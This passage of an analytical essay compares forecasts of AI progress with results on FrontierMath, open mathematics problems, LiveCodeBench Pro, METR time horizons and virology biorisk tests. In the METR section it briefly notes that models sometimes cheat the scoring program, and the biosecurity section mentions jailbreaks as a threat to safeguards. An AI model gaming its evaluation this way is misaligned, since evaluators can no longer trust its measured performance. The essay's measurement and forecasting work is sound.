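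The same calculation applies to GPT-5.4 Pro, which set a record of 50% on the original version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Its score on the corrected problems might have been anywhere from 75% to 87%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of the apparent gain between these two models therefore came from corrections to the test. The models were also improving, since Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newer model, by 13 points on the corrected Tier 4.

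### Whether the results beat the forecasts

For the end-of-2025 question, the forecast, the starting score and the result all refer to the original version of Tiers 1–3. The result was about 10 points above the experts' median forecast.

LEAP's rules for the 2027 and 2030 questions require a score on the April 2025 version even if Epoch changes the problems, so the scores of 87% and 94% on the corrected version don't settle either question. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% is better evidence because it was on the original version. It matched the public's median forecast for 2030 and was five points below the experts' median for the end of 2027, with more than 18 months to go.

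If faulty problems limit the maximum score on the original version to 57% or 67%, a model can reach the experts' median forecast of 75% for 2030 only by reproducing the mistakes in the answer file. The median could therefore prove too high on the terms of the question, even though AI can now solve nearly all of the problems in their corrected form. LEAP's organisers foresaw that Epoch might revise the test, but their remedy depends on the old version being a good measure. For most purposes the forecast was far too low, because the panellists were trying to predict how much of this mathematics AI could do and did not know that a third of the problems might be unanswerable.

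OpenAI's access to most of the solutions does not seem to have raised the scores much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Anthropic has no such access, so access can't explain Fable 5's score.

### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems

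In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. AI's contribution counts as substantial if it is original and important and people would have been unlikely to produce it without AI. A panel of five mathematicians decides whether the contribution qualifies.

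The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Much of the disagreement was about how far test scores carry over to open problems. Panellists with high forecasts cited the Olympiad gold medals and the rising scores on FrontierMath. Those with low forecasts replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. They also pointed out that models were solving less than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4.

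The authorities also disagreed. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. In June the president of the Clay Institute said AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of them.

AI researchers in general expected a much longer wait than the LEAP experts did. In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. The LEAP experts gave probabilities of 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. A straight line between these puts even odds at about 2038, some 16 years before the researchers' median. LEAP's milestone was easier, because it also counts help to a human mathematician. Its panellists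 also answered after the Olympiad results of July 2025, and they could win prizes for accuracy.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

AI Impacts published its survey in September 2026. That month, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

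The Navier–Stokes solution came about 12 months after LEAP's survey closed. If the median expert had spread the 10% evenly over the roughly 27 months between the survey's close and the 2027 deadline, the chance of a solution that soon would have been between 4% and 5%. This was a much bigger miss than the one on FrontierMath for 2025, where the result was inside the typical expert's middle range. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

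Some of the low probabilities may have been due to the resolution rules. LEAP's question resolves yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that a solution exists. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and in the Poincaré case the gap was more than seven years. Many of the panellists with low forecasts argued that this delay made a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. LEAP's rules require only a report, so the institute could settle the question before awarding a prize. But if it reports nothing until then, the 2027 question will resolve no, because the prize can't be awarded before September 2028. The 10% forecast would then look accurate about how the question resolved, even though it was too low as a forecast of the mathematics.

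Delays of this kind can't explain the AI Impacts median, which was about 28 years too late. This is the largest miss in this case, although people who publish at AI conferences aren't necessarily skilled at forecasting.

### From test problems to open ones

Todd and many LEAP panellists had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but they were wrong about mathematics. Within a year of the unexpectedly high FrontierMath scores, AI was solving problems that no one had been able to solve, which forecasters had considered less likely than the high scores.

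AI had solved other open problems before the Navier–Stokes problem. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that a single success shows little without a control, since the company might have tried many open problems until it solved one. It adds that a mathematician has since got the same result from a model already on sale. This is a good objection to the idea that the new model was a major advance, but not to carry-over. If a public model could already disprove the conjecture, the ability existed before anyone had reported it, as with davinci-002 on MATH.

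In August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had solved ten major open problems at a cost of roughly $2,000. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that two models already in use could also solve one of the ten, so part of the sudden progress came from people finally asking models to solve such problems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved a Millennium problem. A list of successes usually leaves out such failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI succeeds on a typical open problem.

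For that we need a fixed set of problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of up to 12 pages, and thirty specialists graded the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra that uses far more computing power, got nine for $1,888. Both scores were two higher than in the previous round. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a harder test with 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each system has a fixed budget, so the results will show the problems it fails to solve as clearly as those it solves.

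First Proof also found that good benchmark scores carry over to research better for some models than for others. Epoch had estimated in May that models with downloadable weights were about four months behind the leaders on general benchmarks. The only such model in First Proof, Kimi K3, got none of the ten problems right, and the reviewers thought it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025, which is at least six months older. The comparison is rough because there were so few problems, but it suggests that benchmarks can understate the gap between two models in research.

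Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose problems, explain their proofs and cite earlier work. People chose the problems here, only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and even ProofCouncil's explanations were often poor.

### Why other fields may differ

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. As Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains, answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes in training. Checking also helps after training. Someone who wants to prove a theorem can have a model write a thousand attempts in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep the one that works. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can therefore be valuable to a mathematician, though it would be useless to an accountant or a nurse, who has no such way to filter out the failures.

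A proof is also finished once someone has written and checked it, but most work has to pass through slower stages. LEAP's background notes on drug discovery give an average of 10.5 years from the first human trials to approval. At that pace, a drug entering trials in 2026 would reach patients in about 2036, however well AI does on biology tests in the meantime. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2030, and an unexpectedly high benchmark score is a weak reason to raise that forecast.

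Early evidence suggests a smaller underestimate for ordinary office work. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026.

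## The LEAP panel on programming: LiveCodeBench Pro and METR time horizons

LEAP's panellists also forecast how well AI would program. In late 2025 they predicted scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark drawn from programming contests. In spring 2026 they predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete. Both times, a single new model made most or all of the expected progress within weeks. But the first result is probably based on only five solved problems, and the second depends on a measure with wide error bars.

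### Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro

The benchmark takes its problems from the contest website Codeforces and from two international competitions, one for university students and one for school students. Its developers keep adding new problems, because a model may have seen the old ones and their solutions in training. The benchmark launched in June 2025 with 584 problems, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. According to the developers' paper, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model at the time solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, with one attempt at each and no outside tools.

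LEAP's survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the forecast for 2030 about five years early.

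### Five problems out of fifteen

A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The post does not give the size of the set. According to the same reader, no earlier model had solved more than one problem, which makes the previous record 7%. If the reader's count is right, the experts' forecasts amount to two solved problems in 2026 and five by 2030.

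The commenter also argued that the advance was smaller than it looks. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two. But it added more than two if it failed to solve any of those three. In addition, LEAP asked about the best single model, and combining the older models' results overstates how well any one of them did. The comment does show how much chance affects scores this low, since each of the four models could easily have solved none or two.

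We can estimate the size of that chance element by treating the 15 problems as a random sample of hard contest problems. If p is the share solved and n the number of problems, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.333 × 0.667/15) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. An exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such problems that GPT-5.2 could solve runs from 12% to 62%. The experts' 14% is just inside it. A model that could really solve 14% of hard problems would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck alone could explain the result, but it is not the likeliest explanation.

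The resolution rule makes high scores more likely. The best score on any quarterly set counts, so random variation between quarters can raise the answer but not lower it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that models may do worse on later sets of problems, but the question will still resolve at 33% or more. Suppose a model can solve 20% of hard problems. On one set of 15, it has a 16% chance of scoring 33% or more. Over four independent sets, it has a 51% chance of doing so at least once, and its best score averages 31%. The effect is larger when several companies enter models or when some quarters have easier problems than others.

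Because of the rule, the final answer will probably overstate how well the best model does on a typical set. Forecasters who knew the rule could have allowed for this, so it doesn't excuse forecasts that were too low.

Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, reports that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025, but he does not name the model or the set of problems. The most likely way to reconcile this with GPT-5.2's 33% is that another model or another quarter's problems produced a higher score, which the rule would accept. Of all sets with fewer than 30 problems, only a set of 15 can give both 33% (five solved) and 53% (eight solved). This supports the commenter's figure if both scores come from sets of the same size. But 53% was also the best score on the medium problems at the launch, so Todd may have cited that score by mistake.

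If 53% is right, the best score by the end of 2025 was already 20 points above the median expert's forecast for 2030. It was still below the forecasts of the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters, who expected at least 60% by 2030.

Todd was still using the 53% figure in October 2026. Codesota's April 2026 ranking, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, gives Elo ratings instead of percentages, and models earn more for solving harder problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first with 2,439 and GPT-5 second with 2,176. GPT-5.2 was not on the list. Converting these ratings into a share of hard problems solved requires knowing each problem's difficulty, so they don't show which of the two percentages is correct.

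### How METR measures a time horizon

LEAP's other programming question was about the 80% time horizon, the measure that AI 2027's forecasting model extrapolated. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four steps METR uses to estimate it.

METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026.

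Second, METR works out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For two people who need two hours and eight hours, that is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. METR uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable timings.

Third, it gives the AI model tools for running code and lets it try each task six times. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program, and rescore them.

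Fourth, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^b = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes on the older collection of tasks. These figures imply that b is about 0.8, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

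A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and models usually finish much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

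From 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, and the date when a model would first reach eight hours. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the median forecasts.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | First 80% horizon of 8 hours |
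|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's median forecast but was 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. The experts had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours over the rest of the year, and Mythos alone had already raised it by 1.6 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the same model at 4 hours, which would exceed all three medians, but the institute's figure is more precise and refers to a specific METR update.

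Todd says that AI reached a time horizon of three hours in April, probably because he counts from the model's release rather than from METR's measurement. If so, a model with twice the stated record already existed when the survey opened, so the starting figure was out of date, as were those for two of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey.

The forecast rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR found for 2019 to 2025. But METR also found faster doubling in recent years, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, 1.5 hours would grow to about 5.8 and 11 hours respectively by the end of 2026. (METR calculated the rates for 50% horizons, but says the trend at 80% is very similar.) Most panellists therefore forecast a return to the slower long-run pace. Todd's own forecast of 6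 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, was close to the trend since 2023.

The Mythos result, well beyond 30 minutes, is evidence that time horizons kept growing fast, although there was a reasonable argument for expecting a slowdown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models released since 2023 had passed through this easier range, so part of their fast growth might not have continued.

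### Where the year-end forecast stands

In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track. On 20 November, METR released a new version of its time-horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

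A model would pass the experts' median with a time horizon only 10% longer than the one METR measured in May, and the superforecasters' median with one 13% longer. Even at the slow pace of one doubling every seven months, horizons grow by that much in about a month. Both medians are therefore almost certainly too low as forecasts of what AI could do by the end of 2026.

Indirect estimates also suggest that the 80% horizon is longer than 3.5 hours. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so people have inferred newer models' horizons from their index scores. Naam compares such estimates with data from inside two AI companies, and his ratios imply horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. These figures are extrapolations from a general index, not measurements, but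 they would have to be far too high for 3.5 hours to be correct.

However, the question resolves on published measurements, which depend on which models METR chooses to test. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In spring 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models it had not measured.

Changing the set of tasks can also change a model's measured time horizon, even if the model stays the same. When METR enlarged its collection in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes are several times larger than the gap between the May measurement and the forecasts. A question writer who wants to measure progress since April has to specify which collection counts, as LEAP did for FrontierMath.

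### How uncertain the measurements are

Most of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 have estimated times. To locate a model's horizon, METR also needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has few that the best models usually fail.

Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% time horizon is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

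LEAP's choice of the 80% horizon avoids part of this problem. In May some commentators worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because the model's 50% horizon was around 16 hours. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that plenty of room remained at 80% success. An 80% horizon of three hours is in a range where METR has more tasks, and more of them have human timings. Marcus also complained more broadly that 50% success is a low standard that doesn't measure reliability, and that there was no data at 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

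Errors in the human timings matter less for a forecast of growth than for the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating those timings as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 3.1 hours for Mythos could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out when comparing models. Such an error would not change the proportional rise from 1.5 to 3.1 hours either. The trend could still be biased if METR used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

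### The eight-hour mark

Superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030. But in the XPT, experts had predicted more AI progress than superforecasters, and in LEAP's late 2025 survey they still tended to do so when the two groups differed.

Superforecasters may have changed their minds faster. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the most important technology of a decade and 8 the most important of a century. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date than experts for artificial general intelligence, 2047 against 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. These differences show that the superforecasters'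 earlier caution was not a fixed habit, but not that they have become the better guide to AI.

All three groups' eight-hour forecasts are hard to reconcile with their forecasts for 2026. The experts expected the horizon to double about every seven months until the end of 2026, when it would be 3.4 hours. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings more, so reaching it at the end of 2030 would mean one doubling about every three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling every 20 months after 2026, and the public's imply one every seven or eight years.

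Some panellists may have expected METR to stop publishing, or progress to hit an obstacle. Others may have answered the two forms of question inconsistently, since someone who thinks of eight hours as far beyond 1.5 hours may not work out how few doublings separate them. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above the May measurement. A model would reach eight hours in early November 2026 at the pace since 2023, or by the end of January 2027 at the slower pace since 2019.

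### Time horizons and work inside AI companies

An eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that AI can do a full day of a programmer's work. Naam's main argument is that horizons measured on real work are far shorter. On tasks that staff gave to AI, the 80% success horizon was only about nine minutes of human work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

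Part of the gap exists because METR times hired professionals who are new to each task, and someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, and a program can check the answers. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead.

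Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. This objection is more serious because a growing gap, unlike a constant one, would affect estimates of the pace of progress. Researchers may also hand over harder and vaguer tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found little sign of slower growth on somewhat more realistic tasks, but did not rule it out for a software engineer's whole job.

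The gap is larger in some other kinds of work. METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

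## The virology test that most experts expected to stand until 2030

LEAP's panellists forecast test scores but did not have to say what a high score would mean outside the test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to do both in an earlier study on whether large language models (LLMs) make a human-caused epidemic more likely. It collected their answers between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

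The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had a doctorate. Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under each of 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. One assumption was that AI would match a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and respondents also forecast when that would happen.

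### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the VCT to measure how well AI models can help with experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what caused it or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions, which other specialists checked. The developers left out the most hazardous material and dropped any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions.

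Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The official answers are the consensus of a few specialists, and individual virologists identified that consensus less often than SecureBio had expected. The low human scores may therefore partly reflect disagreement among experts. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have trained on the writing of the whole field.

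The Forecasting Research Institute required AI to match the best of five teams, a higher bar than matching the average virologist. People who pool their knowledge should come closer to a consensus answer than one person working alone.

### A level that AI had already reached

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent thought AI would not reach the best team's level until after 2030. Most experts expected AI to gain the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, and the superforecasters also expected this to take until about 2030. After collecting the forecasts, the institute worked with SecureBio to measure how well teams of virologists do on the VCT. They found that o3 already matched the best team in April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late.

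Much of this error concerned what models could already do. When SecureBio tested older models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, outscored the median virologist. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, better than about three-quarters of the virologists. Both models were available before the survey opened. The best team's level was higher, but a forecaster who knew these results would have had little reason to expect the remaining gap to last six years.

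Respondents could not have looked up the results, because SecureBio did not publish them until April 2025. In the XPT, superforecasters who started from an out-of-date MATH record could have found the new one. Here, respondents had to guess both how good AI already was and how fast it would improve, and a single date isn't enough to tell which guess was wrong. Someone who expected rapid progress from a score near zero might give the same date as someone who correctly guessed the current score and expected almost no progress. The institute could have separated the two errors by also asking respondents to estimate the current best score.

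Biologists could have learned how capable the models already were by trying them on their own problems, but many probably hadn't. SecureBio asked some of the virologists in its project whether they used LLMs at work, and all said no. Almost all expected that a model that could match them on such questions would make them much more productive. If the surveyed experts were similar, they knew how hard the questions were but not how well AI could answer them.

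The past trend also became visible only afterwards. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold, doubling at least every 15 months on average. A forecaster with those scores could have extrapolated to a much earlier date.

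### Saying in advance what a pass would mean

The median expert's answers about the risk in 2028 were as follows.

| Assumption | Chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. A forecast of this kind, which gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens, is a conditional forecast. Write E for the epidemic and C for AI reaching the best team's level by early 2026. A consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy

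P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C).

The last term can't be negative, so P(C) is at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Anyone who gave exactly the median answers therefore thought it unlikely that AI would pass the test by early 2026, which fits a median date after 2030. On learning that AI has passed, such a person should raise their estimate to about 1.5%, unless they have since learned something else that changes it.

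The design is useful because respondents said how much a pass would worry them before they saw the result. Otherwise, someone worried about AI could call any high score alarming, and a sceptic could say that the test never measured anything important. TIME reported that the institute planned to go back to the respondents, and those who have not raised their estimates can then explain why.

They might have good reasons for a smaller increase than the conditional forecast implied. Respondents who imagined a pass in early 2026 were imagining much faster progress than they expected, and probably more capable AI in other respects by 2028 as well. But AI passed partly because existing models were already better at these questions than respondents realised, which is less alarming than a sudden acceleration. We also can't check the forecasts by counting epidemics, because a yearly risk of 0.3% means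 one about every 330 years, and 1.5% means one about every 67.

A later survey suggests that experts' risk estimates did not rise fivefold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that the institute ran in the second half of 2025, after SecureBio had published o3's score. The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader and also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The comparison with the earlier conditional forecast is imperfect because the two panels were different and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. But the survey is a reason to doubt that experts in general responded to the pass as the first panel had said it would.

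Under the safeguards in the table, AI companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety rules). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Respondents thought these measures together would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. TIME applies the 0.4% to the scenario in which AI passes the VCT, but respondents gave it for the one in which AI helps non-experts make a virus.

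Oddly, the experts estimated a slightly higher risk if AI reached a given test score than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The difference may be noise. Some may also have worried more about what trained people could do with expert advice. But judging by these estimates, many experts seem to have assumed that a model that did well on the VCT would be a great help in a laboratory.

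### A laboratory trial with novices

METR (2026) points out that o3's score left open whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included o3, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

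Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the AI users (5.2%) and five of the others (6.6%) did. AI users did better at one core task, growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and AI users were more likely than the others to reach every step but one.

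So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have been no help or may have more than doubled people's chances, but a fivefold effect is very unlikely.

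On written tests, AI helps novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the VCT. But the models did better still on their own, which suggests that novices don't get all the help a model could give. The sample was small, with ten people without scientific backgrounds doing the written tasks and 47 with scientific training doing the programming ones.

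Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the VCT's questions in the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, participants who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

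Between the second week and the eighth, participants who used AI came to think that the models were helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial doesn't set an upper limit on the danger. It tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and people with some laboratory experience might benefit more from using it. But the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the work, so participants faced fewer obstacles than they would have on their own.

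In 2025, OpenAI also raised its biological and chemical risk rating to "high". Many AI Digest respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but a model could also receive that rating for giving meaningful help to people with basic training. Epoch AI concludes that the respondents underestimated this kind of help. But the rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and the laboratory trial, which used mostly earlier models, found only modest signs of such help.

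AI developers still use the VCT, with caveats. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes it as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the connection between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

### Forecasts of the trial

Before the trial's results came out, the 77 respondents in the institute's second survey predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

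| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much from AI. The trial was large enough to show this, though too small to measure the difference between its two groups precisely. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the median superforecaster predicted, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance of four or fewer of the 77 AI users succeeding.

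Virologists overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by ten percentage points, close to the superforecasters' eight, so their larger errors came mainly from underestimating how hard the tasks were for beginners. In the XPT, domain experts had done better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks. Here the superforecasters did better, but with only 17 virologists the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

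Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The institute also asked for new conditional forecasts based on laboratory results. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That is less than half the 1.5% the first panel gave for a pass on the VCT. If half of the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%, almost the same as the first panel's 1.25% for AI that lets half of non-experts make a virus. The two panels therefore roughly agreed about the danger of novices succeeding in a laboratory. The first panel's estimate for the VCT looks high by comparison, probably because its members expected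 test scores to carry over to laboratory work more fully than they did in the trial.

Respondents expected only slow improvement in the laboratory. Their median forecast for novices with AI was a 7% success rate if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

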